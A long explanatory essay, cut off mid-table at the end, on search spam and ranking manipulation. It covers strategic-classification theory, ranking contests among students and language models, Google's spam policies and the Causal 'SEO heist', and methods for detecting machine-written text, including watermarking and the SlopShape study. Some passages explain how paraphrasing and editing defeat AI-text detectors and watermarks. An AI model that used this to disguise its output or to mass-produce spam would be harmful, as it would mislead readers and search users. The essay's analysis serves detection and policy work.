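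So a filter needs signals that are hard to fake relative to the value of a good ranking. A signal's record on old data can be misleading. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a social network that ranks pages. The number of likes may predict quality well, but likes are easy to game, so a model built to withstand gaming would give them little weight.

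Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian service for recommending places. They scored 15 features by how difficult or self-defeating each would be for a spammer to change. A spammer can easily change the number of words or capital letters, but followers are harder to get. Removing a phone number or web address defeats the purpose of a review posted to advertise it. A filter that used these scores beat a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming and the scores were partly wrong. However, the gaming was simulated, and the researchers call their scores rather arbitrary.

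Fluent writing on the right topic used to be one of the features that were hard for authors to produce. A language model makes it almost as easy as adding extra words or capital letters.

### What a publisher can afford to lose

The cost of a page also determines whether it is worth publishing. Suppose a page that ranks earns $1 a month. A page that cost $50 to write takes 50 months to earn that back, while one that cost $0.05 takes a day and a half. If a search engine removes both pages after three months, the first publisher has lost $47 and the second has made $2.95.

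Now suppose that the filter blocks most pages immediately and the rest earn $1 a month for a year. If each page costs $50 to produce, the publisher would lose money even without a filter. If each page costs $0.05, the filter has to block about 99.6% of them to make the business unprofitable. A filter with the 86% recall that Ntoulas and his colleagues achieved would leave this publisher an average income of about $1.66 per five-cent page.

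### The burden on honest authors

Raising the threshold has a cost for honest authors too. In the example with a threshold of 8, a page of quality 6 deserves to rank, but its author has to spend 1 unit on raising the score, which is all that the ranking is worth. Milli and colleagues call the average of this cost, over everyone who deserves to pass, the social burden:

B = E[ min c(x, x′) | x deserves to pass ]

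The minimum is over all versions x′ that the filter would accept. For a broad class of cost functions, they proved that any rule more accurate than the ordinary one (the rule that would be best if nobody gamed it) also imposes a greater burden. The most accurate rule is therefore the most burdensome one worth considering. They recommend weighing accuracy against burden, which will often mean choosing a threshold between those of the ordinary rule and the most accurate one.

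The burden also differs between groups. If every change takes one group twice as much effort as another, its burden is twice as large, and the gap grows as the threshold rises. Suppose that raising a page's quality by one point takes a small publisher 1 unit of effort, because it has no search specialist. Lifting a page from 6 to the threshold of 8 would take 2 units, and the reward is worth only 1, so the publisher gives up. A threshold that was exactly right for everyone else then produces a false positive.

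People who adapt to a scoring system can also start with different scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. When they modelled lenders raising the required score to guard against gaming, the extra burden fell more heavily on these Black borrowers.

### When authors compete for first place

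Unlike a spam filter, which can let any number of pages pass, a ranking has only one first place. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, asked what happens when authors choose their topics to win that place. Search engines traditionally put the page most likely to be relevant first, which is the best policy if the pages are fixed but can be a poor one if authors adapt to it.

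An example with two equally popular topics and two publishers shows why. Anna can write about the first topic with a quality of 1 and about the second with a quality of 0.99. Ben can write only about the first, with a quality of 0.99. Readers would do best if Anna took the second topic and Ben the first, for a total quality of 1.98. But Anna earns slightly more by writing about the first topic and outranking Ben. Nobody then covers the second topic, and readers get a total of 1.

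Ben Basat and colleagues proved that, when publishers differ in skill like this, the best possible outcome can be up to twice as good for readers as the one that selfish publishers settle on. Some randomness in the ranking can reduce this gap. If the engine tosses a coin whenever two pages are nearly equal in quality, Anna can expect only 0.5 from the first topic, so she moves to the second. The engine sometimes shows a slightly worse page, but it has better pages to choose from. With two publishers, a rule of this kind cuts the worst-case ratio from 2 to 1.683.

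The model fits honest rivals better than it fits spammers. It assumes that a publisher earns more from a page that is more useful to readers, but a publisher paid per visit can earn just as much from a useless page.

### Students who copied the winner

Real authors don't know the ranking rule. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) studied how people adapt without knowing the rule. They ran contests among 52 students on a course about search. For each of 31 queries, such as "used car parts", five or six students wrote texts of up to 150 words, which a hidden system ranked using 25 features. The contests lasted eight rounds. Between rounds, the students saw the ranking and their rivals' texts and could revise their own. High ranks earned extra credit towards the exam.

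Students who lost made their texts more like the previous winner's. The researchers showed that this strategy minimises the worst possible regret for an author who knows only the past rankings and believes that there is a single best kind of text. The habit was so regular that a program could use it to predict winners without knowing the ranking rule. In rounds where the previous winner lost, the program correctly classified 87.8% of texts as winners or losers, compared with 75.3% for calling every text a loser.

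The share of texts that human judges considered relevant generally fell over the eight rounds. Raifer and colleagues attribute this to the students' efforts to rank well, but the contest's design also contributed. From the second round, the system rewarded texts for differing from a relevant example that everyone had received at the start, and some students added irrelevant material to make their texts different. Keyword stuffing became more common after the fifth round, once the organisers had increased the reward for ranking high.

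### Contests between language models

Researchers have since put language models in the students' place. *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes contests in which bots competed against people. The bots had to improve a document's ranking while keeping it well written and faithful to the original. According to *RLRF* (2025), models that rely only on prompts can match human publishers in single-round contests. Models trained in the same study on feedback from a ranking system beat the prompted ones.

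In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) ran much longer contests with no human authors. Each contest had 30 queries and 30 rounds, with four or five players per query. A five-player contest produced 4,500 documents. The players were small language models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, each given a persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. The researchers tried three ranking systems, one that matches words and two that compare meanings.

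The documents became less varied than those in a similar contest among students, even though the instructions discouraged copying. The choice of language model also affected the course of a contest more than the choice of ranking system. But all the players in a contest used the same model and differed only in their personas, which probably made their texts more alike. Publishers on the web can choose among many models, so texts there may be more varied.

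*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that losers imitate winners in ranking contests, whether the contestants are people, language models or a mix of both. A search engine can easily drop exact copies of a successful page, but someone with a language model can reword the page as many times as they like.

### Hidden rules, repeated play and new identities

Most of the theory assumes that authors know the rule. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) still does not cover hidden rules, although search engines keep many signals private. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge an unrealistic assumption and developed efficient ways to learn enough about a simple spam filter to defeat it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models authors who estimate the rule from examples they can observe.

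People also share what they learn. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance writers who used private chat groups to exchange advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Keeping a ranking method secret therefore adds a mostly one-off cost to gaming it. If a publisher spends $1,000 finding out what works, that comes to $100 per page on a ten-page site, but only one cent per page on a site with 100,000 pages.

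Another simplification is that each side moves only once. On the web, authors keep revising their pages and search engines keep revising their filters, and the process may never settle. *The Search for Stability* (2023) finds that two families of ranking rules are stable as publishers keep improving their positions, and compares them with ranking purely by relevance. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) finds that, even with a known and fixed rule, whether a stable outcome exists becomes a much subtler question once each document competes for several queries. A search engine that retrains its filter on the latest spam also changes the rule.

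The models also give each author only one identity, so an author can't escape a demotion by starting again. In practice, a spammer can abandon a demoted site and open another. Suppose a new domain costs $10 and a thousand generated pages cost $50. If each page ranks and earns $1 a month, the site repays its cost in less than two days, so a demotion after a month comes far too late to make it unprofitable. The spammer can also open twenty such sites, vary them slightly and copy whichever survives. Google's slow recovery process seriously threatens a business with one established site, but a spammer can avoid the wait by spending $60 on a new site, unless that site also needs something that takes time to earn, such as links from sites that people already trust.

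## 2022 to 2024: from a rule against automation to a rule against scaled content

### "Automatically generated content"

At the start of April 2022, Google's main list of forbidden practices included the bare entry "Automatically generated content". For years that had mostly meant shuffled words and clumsy machine translation. But by then site owners were writing articles with GPT-3, the much more fluent successor to GPT-2, and wanted to know whether the rule covered these too.

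John Mueller answered them in a public question session on 1 April, according to Search Engine Land's *Google doesn’t want your AI-generated SEO spam content*. Search Engine Journal's *Google Says AI Generated Content Is Against Guidelines* quotes his answer. Mueller suspected that the new tools wrote a little better than the old ones, but he put the new tools in the same category as programs that swap in synonyms. He said that Google considered the text spam because it was still automatically generated, and that "currently it's all against the webmaster guidelines."

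Mueller replied, "I can't claim that," when asked whether Google could tell machine-written text from human writing. The web spam team could act on such text if it came across any. Mueller expected a cat-and-mouse game, and thought that people might eventually use the tools as they use grammar checkers, or to produce first drafts that they would correct by hand.

Taken literally, Mueller's answer banned much respectable publishing. An editor at Search Engine Journal pointed out that the Associated Press had been using AI to produce some of its stories since 2014. Google's more detailed page on the rule was narrower, covering only content intended to manipulate rankings and not help users. Within two weeks, Google had added "intended to manipulate search rankings" to the main list as well. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Now Says Automatically Generated Content Against Guidelines* (2022)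 saw no real change in this because the detailed page had long contained those words, but Mueller had left them out when he explained the rule.

Google rewrote its spam policies later in 2022. The new text, which Search Engine Roundtable (2024) reproduces, forbade content "generated programmatically without producing anything original or adding sufficient value" whose main purpose was to manipulate rankings. A page now broke the rule only if software had generated it and its owner's main aim was to manipulate rankings.

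### The guidance of February 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ten weeks later, Google (2023) published guidance on AI that focused almost entirely on why it was used. Appropriate use was acceptable, but using AI mainly to manipulate rankings was spam.

Google defended this by arguing that nobody had thought it reasonable to ban human writing because of the content farms, and that it had changed its ranking systems instead. It also pointed out that automation had long produced useful pages, such as sports scores, weather forecasts and transcripts. Google said AI text was "just content" and would get no special advantage in the rankings.

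According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google advised site owners to ask who created a page, how, and why, and called "why" perhaps the most important question. Google recommended disclosing the use of AI where readers might wonder how a page was made, but did not require it.

On detection, Google wrote only that SpamBrain and other systems analyse patterns and signals to find spam, "however it is produced". Because the rule was now about purpose, it mattered less that Mueller couldn't promise to recognise machine-written text. The Decoder suggested another motive. Google had just announced AI features that would put machine-written answers at the top of its own results, so it could hardly have banned machine-written text on other sites. That may well have played a part, but the argument from weather forecasts holds whatever the motive was.

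### Why light editing defeated the old test

The written rule still applied only to automated content, and that condition was becoming impossible to check. Suppose a language model drafts a page for five cents, and an editor who earns $20 an hour spends three minutes rewriting the opening and cutting a paragraph, which adds $1 to the cost. Most of the words came from the model, but a person has read, changed and approved the page, so it is unclear whether it counts as automated.

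The rule didn't say how much of a page a human had to write for the page to be exempt. A reviewer couldn't have measured that share, because a finished page contains no record of its drafts. Software for detecting machine-written text is unreliable, especially when the text has been edited. Automation was, in the terms of Hardt and his colleagues, a feature that publishers could change cheaply. For $1 a page, a publisher could at least dispute that the page broke the rule, and the page would still cost a small fraction of the $50 that a human-written one might.

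Elizabeth Tucker, a director of product management, gave a similar explanation in Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024). Google had designed the old rule for cases where automation was obviously involved, but it was no longer always clear whether a page was purely automated. The new rule, against scaled content abuse, drops the condition about automation and depends instead on whether there are many pages.

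| Pages made in large numbers | Rule before March 2024 | Rule since March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model output, made mainly to rank | Violation | Violation |
| The same text after light editing | Disputable | Violation |
| Filler typed by freelancers, made mainly to rank | Not covered | Violation |
| Automated weather forecasts that people use | Allowed | Allowed |

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) presents this as an expansion of the old policy, based on the same principle. That seems fair, since the old policy's wording already made purpose the deciding factor. In practice, a publisher can no longer escape the rule by saying that a human editor was involved. But Google's reviewers still have to work out why somebody made the pages, and they can no longer rely on whether the pages were automated, which was easy to judge when automated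 text was gibberish.

Google was slower to change its instructions for quality raters. It replaced the section on auto-generated content only in January 2025, according to PPC Land, and one of the new sections covers scaled content. Rijo notes that raters should now give a site with such content the lowest grade after examining several of its pages, even if they can't tell how the owner produced them.

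### The Causal case

On 24 November 2023 the marketer Jake Ward announced on X that his team had used AI for an "SEO heist". SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the work of getting pages to rank well. Ward's team had targeted Exceljet, a site with Microsoft Excel tutorials, to benefit his client Causal, a startup that sold business-planning software.

Ward's team downloaded Exceljet's sitemap, a file that lists the address of every page on the site, about 1,800 in all. Because each address described its page, software could turn it into the title of a new article. Byword, a writing tool based on GPT-4, then wrote the articles. The Decoder's *AI-powered "SEO Heist"* (2023) reports that Ward published 1,800 of them within hours.

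Ward claimed 3.6 million visits over 18 months, or about 2,000 per article, and 489,509 in October 2023, according to the Daily Dot. Over roughly the same period, Exceljet fell from about 2 million users a month to just over 1 million. Its owner, David Bruns, told Business Insider (*Inside the first 'SEO heist' of the AI era*, 2023) that some of the articles contained factual errors. One described a feature that Excel doesn't have, and Google had displayed an extract from it prominently in the results as a featured snippet. Exceljet's losses may also have other causes, since Google had changed its ranking and Bruns had rebuilt the site.

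Shortly after Ward's post, Causal's traffic collapsed. Ahrefs, which estimates websites' search traffic, put it at about 610,000 visits in early October and 190,000 in mid-December. These figures are almost certainly monthly, not weekly as Business Insider reports, because Ward's own count for all of October was lower than 610,000. By August 2024 the estimate had fallen to 1,485 visits a month, from 307,158 a year earlier (Law 2024, *The 25 Biggest Traffic Losers in SaaS in 2024*).

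Law, who works at Ahrefs, attributes the collapse to a manual penalty, which is likely but unconfirmed. Google declined to comment on the site, and another Ahrefs employee told Business Insider that normally only deleting many pages would cause such a drop. Causal did eventually remove the articles and redirect their addresses to its blog's front page, which helps explain the very low final figure.

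Google didn't need a new rule to punish Causal. Bruns described the articles as machine-written and not reviewed by any human, so they met both conditions of the old rule. But Google's systems failed to catch them. The articles ranked well for months while SpamBrain and the helpful content system were both running, and fell only after Ward had described the scheme in public. One famous success can't show how often this happened, because publishers rarely publicize the sites that Google's filters stopped on the first day. But a publisher that kept its scheme private might have kept the traffic for much longer.

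Ward defended the articles by arguing that large sites already hire cheap writers who know nothing about the subject and rehash the top few search results. The 2024 policy treats the two kinds of article more or less alike and forbids both.

Before the Causal case, in June 2023, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had reported rapid growth in the number of sites with only AI-written articles, some of which published more than a thousand a day. The Decoder noted that Google earned money from these sites, because many of them carried its advertisements. Publishers of obituary spam rushed out pages about people who had just died, hoping to catch searches by friends and relatives. A search for a private person's name usually finds few other pages, so even a very poor one can rank.

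### A year of product reviews

By early 2024, complaints about Google's results were common. In *It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen* (Confino, 2024), the search consultant Lily Ray said that scammers seemed to be winning. She blamed changes Google made between May and November 2023 to promote forum posts and other content from ordinary users. Spammers had responded by putting their links on Reddit, LinkedIn and other sites the new ranking favoured.

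The best independent measurements from this period come from *Is Google Getting Worse?* by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024). They used two public lists of product categories to write 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", and collected the top 20 results for each from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They first did this in August 2022, then repeated it about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, which gave them 6.6 million results to analyse.

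They looked especially at affiliate links, which earn a publisher a commission when a reader buys the product. These links are legitimate, but they give publishers a reason to spend money on ranking well instead of testing products. For comparison, the team ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that searches 200 million popular pages with a fairly simple word-matching formula. The two lead researchers also classified the sites that appeared most often. They used "review farm" for sites that publish many low-effort reviews alongside some superficial editorial content, and "spam" for sites with no genuine editorial content.

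| | Google (through Startpage) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Frequent sites classed as spam | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |
| Frequent sites classed as review farms | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% |

Only 2.35% of pages in the whole collection had affiliate links. On Google and Bing, higher-ranked pages had more of these links on average, and their text was more repetitive. The correlation between rank and the average number of affiliate links was 0.99, but among individual pages the pattern was too weak to predict where any one would rank.

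ChatNoir found less affiliate content partly because it found less of what the user had asked for. Only 39% of its results were reviews, compared with 54% of Google's. Nobody tries to rank well on ChatNoir either, but if Google adopted its formula, spammers would start stuffing keywords again. ChatNoir's better figures therefore do not mean that it is the better search engine.

Over the year, spam sites usually disappeared quickly, often within two weeks of one of Google's updates. Affiliate pages lost ground after the updates of September 2022, February 2023 and April 2023, and slowly regained some of it each time. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that the updates had a noticeable but mostly short-lived effect. Even so, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Bing started out worse but improved more, cutting the number of affiliate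 links on its most link-heavy pages by almost 70% between February and August 2023.

The variety of words on the pages, calculated as the number of different words divided by the total, fell throughout the year on all three engines. ChatGPT came out that year, and the researchers mention AI-generated text as a possible reason for the simple, repetitive writing they found. But they didn't test for it, and templates or unmotivated freelancers can produce the same kind of writing.

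The two researchers classified the sites independently and agreed in 76% of cases. In seven cases they disagreed about whether a site was a review farm or a magazine, and in five about whether it was a review farm or spam. If two specialists who have read the pages can't agree on such cases, a filter trained on human labels will learn an uncertain boundary.

Google objected that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect the quality of Search across billions of queries a day. That is a fair objection to the paper's title, and the paper itself describes product reviews as especially vulnerable. But the objection does not rebut the findings about product reviews, which are lucrative and therefore attract the people most determined to get past a filter. Google also told Confino that numerous third parties had found its results significantly better than its competitors'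 for other types of queries, but its quoted statement did not name them.

### March 2024: three policies and two updates

On 5 March 2024 Google announced a core update, a spam update and three new spam policies. The spam update finished on 20 March, according to Justia (2024). The core update took 45 days and finished on 19 April, but Google did not announce this until a week later, Search Engine Land reported.

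The core update changed several of Google's main ranking systems to demote pages that were unhelpful, unpleasant to use, or seemingly made for search engines rather than people, including sites built to match very specific queries. It also ended the separate helpful content system, which had used a single signal for a whole site. The core systems would now judge helpfulness in a variety of ways. "There's no longer one signal or system used to do this," Google wrote. The systems worked mainly page by page, although some site-wide signals remained. In principle, this should help good pages on mediocre sites. But site owners whose traffic fell could no longer trace the fall to one named system with a published description.

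Scaled content abuse was the broadest of the new policies. Tucker gave Search Engine Roundtable the example of pages that start as if they will answer a popular question, continue with a lot of padding and end without an answer.

The policy on expired domain abuse covers people who buy a lapsed web address for the reputation it earned under its previous owner, including trusted links that a new site lacks. Bevendorff and colleagues had already found spam on several sites that had probably been sold or hijacked. Google's examples include casino pages on a former elementary school site and affiliate content on a former government agency site. Using an old address for a new, original site is still allowed. Google says that expired domain abuse "isn't something people accidentally do", and purpose is unusually easy to infer here because the evidence lies in the history of the address rather than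 in the text.

In site reputation abuse, the owner of a respected site publishes pages by an outside company, with little or no oversight, so that the pages benefit from the site's ranking. Google's examples include payday loan reviews on an educational site and coupons on a news site whose staff were not involved in producing them. Bevendorff and colleagues had seen something similar in magazines that also ran a low-quality review section. Google gave publishers two months to comply, until 5 May 2024, and this policy later became the most contested of the three.

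Google would not tell Search Engine Roundtable what share of queries the spam update affected, though it had announced this figure for earlier changes such as Panda.

### The removals of the first days

The most visible effect came from human reviewers rather than from either update. Within days, Google issued many manual actions, mostly for "pure spam", its label for the most blatant violations, and whole sites disappeared from the results.

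Google published no total, so outsiders tried to count the sites that had disappeared from its index. Ian Nuttall found that 837 of the 49,345 sites he was tracking, or 1.7%, were gone, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s March 2024 Core Update Impact* (2024). Together those sites had received an estimated 20.7 million visits a month from search and would lose about $447,000 a month in advertising income. That is about $530 a month per site, too little to pay for much human writing.

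Originality.ai, which sells software for detecting AI text, made a larger count in *Can Google Detect and Does it Penalize AI Content* (2024). It checked about 79,000 sites that carried ads from three networks and found 1,446, just under 2%, that were missing from Google's index but had received search traffic in February. The company assumed that Google had removed each of these sites through a manual action, but it had not seen the notices.

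The two percentages are close, but the samples may overlap. Both also leaned towards sites that depend on advertising, so neither percentage should be applied to the web as a whole. Originality.ai excluded sites that used only AdSense, Google's own advertising service, because so many were low quality. Its figure may therefore be too low for publishers in general.

Many reports repeated another of the company's findings, that 100% of the penalised sites had used AI, but this was based on just 14 sites that people had already named on X. In a later sample of 175 high-traffic sites that Google had removed, the company's detector found probable AI text on 151, including 51 where it found almost nothing else. The other 24 showed no clear sign of AI text, as one would expect under rules that also apply to human writing. The company didn't report the same test on similar sites that Google had left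 alone, many of which probably also used AI by 2024, so it is hard to tell whether AI use made removal more likely.

It is also hard to tell how many of the removals were deserved. The consultant Glenn Gabe followed 1,000 of the removed sites and found that none had recovered after two weeks, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Sites Hit By March 2024 Pure Spam Manual Actions Not Recovering* (2024). But Nuttall had seen several sites from his own list reappear, and another consultant, Marie Haynes, thought that some of the penalised blogs had "pretty decent" content. To estimate precision, someone would at least have to judge a random sample of the removed sites without knowing Google's verdict, and nobody outside Google did this.

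The removals also don't show what the new policies added, because pure spam was already a violation before March 2024 and Google could have removed most of these sites under the old rules.

### The claim of a 45% reduction

On 5 March, Google predicted that all this work together would reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. On 26 April, it reported that the reduction was 45%.

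Google wrote that the 40% would come from "the combination of this update and our previous efforts", meaning the March update and work it traced back to 2022. It did not say how much each had contributed, but many people credited the March update alone. Suppose bad content fell from 100 units to 55 over the whole period. If the earlier work had removed 30 units, the March update cut the remaining 70 to 55, or by about 21%. If the earlier work had removed only 10, the update cut the remaining 90 to 55, or by about 39%.

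The starting level is missing too. A 45% reduction could mean that bad results fell from 20% to 11% of what users saw, or from 2% to 1.1%. A user would notice the first drop but probably not the second.

Google made the measurement itself, and described the method only as "our evaluations". It did not publish a definition of low-quality, unoriginal content or the queries it used, and did not say whether results near the top counted for more. The judgements could have come from quality raters, whose guidelines still had a section on auto-generated content at the time, or from a classifier. A classifier would be more worrying if it resembled the ones that set the rankings, because a page that the ranking system wrongly rated as good would then also count as good in the evaluation.

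The figure also covers only one kind of error, low-quality content that appears in search results. If Google demoted every small site on the web, searchers would see much less low-quality content, but they would also lose a lot of good content. Google gave no estimate of how many helpful pages it demoted.

The claim could still be true. Google has the data to measure such a change, and the removal of hundreds of sites in March is consistent with a real reduction. The study by Bevendorff and colleagues, which covers roughly the first half of the period, offers some support, since affiliate spam on Google declined a little. But they found nothing close to a 45% fall in bad content generally, and the vocabulary on the pages became less varied.

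A much larger study, *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), gives a less favourable picture. It collected Google's results for more than a million queries in three rounds. Google completed three core updates and two spam updates during the study, but the average quality of the sites in the results hardly changed. The study does not directly test the 45% figure, because the researchers scored whole domains and would have missed cases where Google replaced a weak page with a better one from the same site. They also warn that averages can hide changes for particular kinds of query.

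They also followed 375 queries for which Google had displayed a banner warning that the results might be poor. By the third round, all of these banners had disappeared, but many of the queries still returned low-quality results.

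## 2023 to 2026: attempts to detect machine-written text

Google's 2024 rule covers worthless mass-produced pages however their owner made them. A reliable detector of machine-written text would still help enforce it, for example by showing that a site's ten thousand articles came from a language model rather than a large staff. Some detectors measure how predictable a text is, and others learn from labelled examples. In a third approach, the language model leaves a hidden mark in the text as it writes.

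### How detectors work

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one, usually a likely one. A detector can run a finished text through a language model and check how likely each token was. The usual summary is perplexity. For a text of n tokens it is

exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(token, given the tokens before it) )

If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Machine-written text tends to have lower perplexity than human writing, though formulaic human prose can score low too. GLTR, which Bahri and his colleagues used to find badly written pages, is a test of this type. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a later test, DetectGPT, which makes small changes to a text and compares the probabilities of the versions. If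 nearly every change makes the text less likely, a model probably wrote it.

A trained classifier learns the differences between human and machine writing from examples of each, so nobody has to decide in advance what to measure. But Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, warn that such classifiers do poorly on kinds of text absent from their training data and may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often. The classifiers also need retraining as language models improve.

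Dathathri and colleagues, who work at Google, developed a watermark called SynthID-Text. It changes how the model picks each token:

1. A program combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to produce a number, the seed. It looks random, but anyone with the key can calculate it again.
2. The seed gives each token in the model's vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for every round of a small tournament.
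3. The model draws candidates according to its usual probabilities, eight of them for a three-round tournament, and pairs them at random. The higher score wins each pair, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

To check a text, the program recalculates the scores and averages them. With only one round, ordinary text averages about 0.5. In watermarked text, the winner scores 1 three times out of four if the two candidates are different tokens, but only half the time if they are the same. If the candidates differ half the time, watermarked text averages 0.625. Over 200 tokens, that is 3.5 standard deviations above the average expected by chance, which is strong evidence of a watermark, but over 20 tokens it is only 1.1, which is very weak evidence. The researchers mostly used 30 rounds, which gives more evidence per token.

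The watermark is also weak where the model has little choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica".

Google compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by at most 0.02% between the two groups, which was not statistically significant. Google now watermarks Gemini's text. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a version of the same method for Claude, to comply with the EU's AI Act. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content.

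Each company has its own watermark key, so Google could look for Gemini's mark on web pages but would need other companies' help to find theirs. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude's detector is in private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. Watermarks are hard to enforce on open models, which people run on their own computers, and heavy editing weakens any mark. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the page.

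### A limit on judging one text

Without a watermark, a detector depends on machines and people writing differently. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved how much this limits any detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC measures how well a detector separates machine-written text from human-written text. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

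TV, the total variation distance, measures how much machine and human writing differ. For any set of texts, you can compare how often a machine and a person would produce a text in that set. TV is the largest difference across all possible sets. If the set with the largest difference contains 60% of machine output and 40% of human writing, TV is 0.2, and the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

The proof starts from the fact that the texts a detector flags form a set, so the share of machine texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Plotting the highest possible share of machine texts flagged against the share of human texts flagged gives a curve, and the area under that curve is the bound.

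| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine texts a detector can catch while flagging 1% of human texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column matters most to a search engine, which must keep its false positive rate low because it handles so many legitimate pages. Even at a TV of 0.5, where the AUROC is fairly high, a detector limited to 1% false positives misses almost half of the machine-written texts.

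Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text would shrink as language models got better at imitating people, and they had some evidence for this. In an artificial language simple enough for an exact calculation, larger models came closer to the original. Larger versions of GPT-2 also came closer to human web text, but the researchers could calculate this only by sorting the whole vocabulary into five groups. Both tests provide little evidence about today's chatbots, because developers train them to be helpful rather than to write like a random person on the web.

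### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a detector often has more than one text to go on. Someone who wants to know whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent, the same bound applies to the whole collection, but the TV between collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as they grow. The number of texts needed is on the order of

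(1/δ²) · log(1/(1 − ε))

where δ is the TV for a single text and ε is the AUROC you want. If machines halve their distance from human writing, the detector needs four times as many texts. Detection becomes impossible only if the two sources are identical.

A detector that flags 60% of machine-written pages and 40% of human-written ones is nearly useless on a single page, but much more accurate on a site with many pages. Classifying a site by whether the detector flags most of its pages gives the wrong answer for 40% of one-page sites, 15% of sites with 25 pages and 2% of sites with 101 pages. Spammers make money from cheap text by publishing more pages, which also gives the detector more evidence.

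Chakraborty and colleagues also ran experiments on news articles and Wikipedia passages. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it was given two texts from the same source instead of one. This increase is suspiciously large, because with typical bell-shaped scores, a second text as informative as the first would raise the AUROC to only about 81%. Something else in the set-up probably helped. It is less doubtful that more text improves detection, since several detectors also did better as texts got longer.

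The weaknesses of site-wide scores apply here too. Pages made from one prompt or template resemble each other, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that detection requires more texts when the texts are not independent. Sites that mix human and machine writing make the result less clear, and spreading pages over many small sites helps a spammer unless the search engine can work out that the sites belong together.

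### SlopShape: detecting structure instead of wording

*SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) tested how well detection works on current models and on the kind of page that companies publish to attract searches. Madler collected 2,250 human-written blog posts from 268 companies that sell to other businesses, using archived copies dated between 2008 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out. A language model wrote a brief based on each post, and five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) each wrote a new post from every brief, for a total of 11,250 machine-written posts.

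No company appeared in both the training and the test material, so a detector couldn't succeed by learning a company's tone of voice. The test set had 290 human posts and 1,450 machine-written ones. Madler reports macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on each kind of post and reaches 100 for a perfect detector. Accuracy would be misleading, because a program that labeled every post "AI" would be right 83% of the time.

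Ordinary detectors did extremely well on unedited posts. A small language model trained as a classifier scored 100.0, as did a classifier that used 144 measurements of writing style, although formatting helped the second one. A third classifier, which used word frequencies, scored 99.3. Detectors can score this high on single posts only if TV is close to 1. At least on this material, unedited machine text is still far from human writing, even though language models have become much better.

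Rewording makes machine-written text harder to detect. Madler cites earlier studies in which automatic paraphrasing cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6% (with 1% of human texts wrongly flagged) and accuracy on paraphrased text was as low as 26%. Madler therefore looked for patterns in how a post presents its argument, adapting the method of *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI-written fiction.

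A language model described each post along 11 dimensions, such as purpose, evidence and audience. It then compared human and machine versions of 100 posts and suggested 457 features on which they might differ. Madler kept these 100 posts out of the later training and testing. He removed the vague, duplicate and unreliable features, leaving 203, of which 176 concern structure and 27 style. Another model scored every post on each feature, and a classifier built from boosted decision trees, much like the filter of Ntoulas and his colleagues, learned to use the scores to tell human posts from machine-written ones.

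The machine-written posts tended to state their thesis before the first section, announce what was coming, contrast a modern approach with an outdated one and restate the thesis at the end. Human posts more often skipped these steps, mentioned specific dates and ran to fewer than 800 words. A classifier using only nine features scored 90.1. Human posts were also more varied, and in 85.6% of cases the human post had the most unusual structure of the six written to the same brief. The structure also gave some indication of which model had written a post. A second classifier picked the right source out of six for 68.6% of posts, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

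Madler tested whether these patterns survive rewording by having each model reword its own posts without changing the facts. This broke up 73% of the posts' 13-word sequences.

| Features used | Unedited posts (macro-F1) | Reworded posts (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure (176) | 97.0 | 96.1 |
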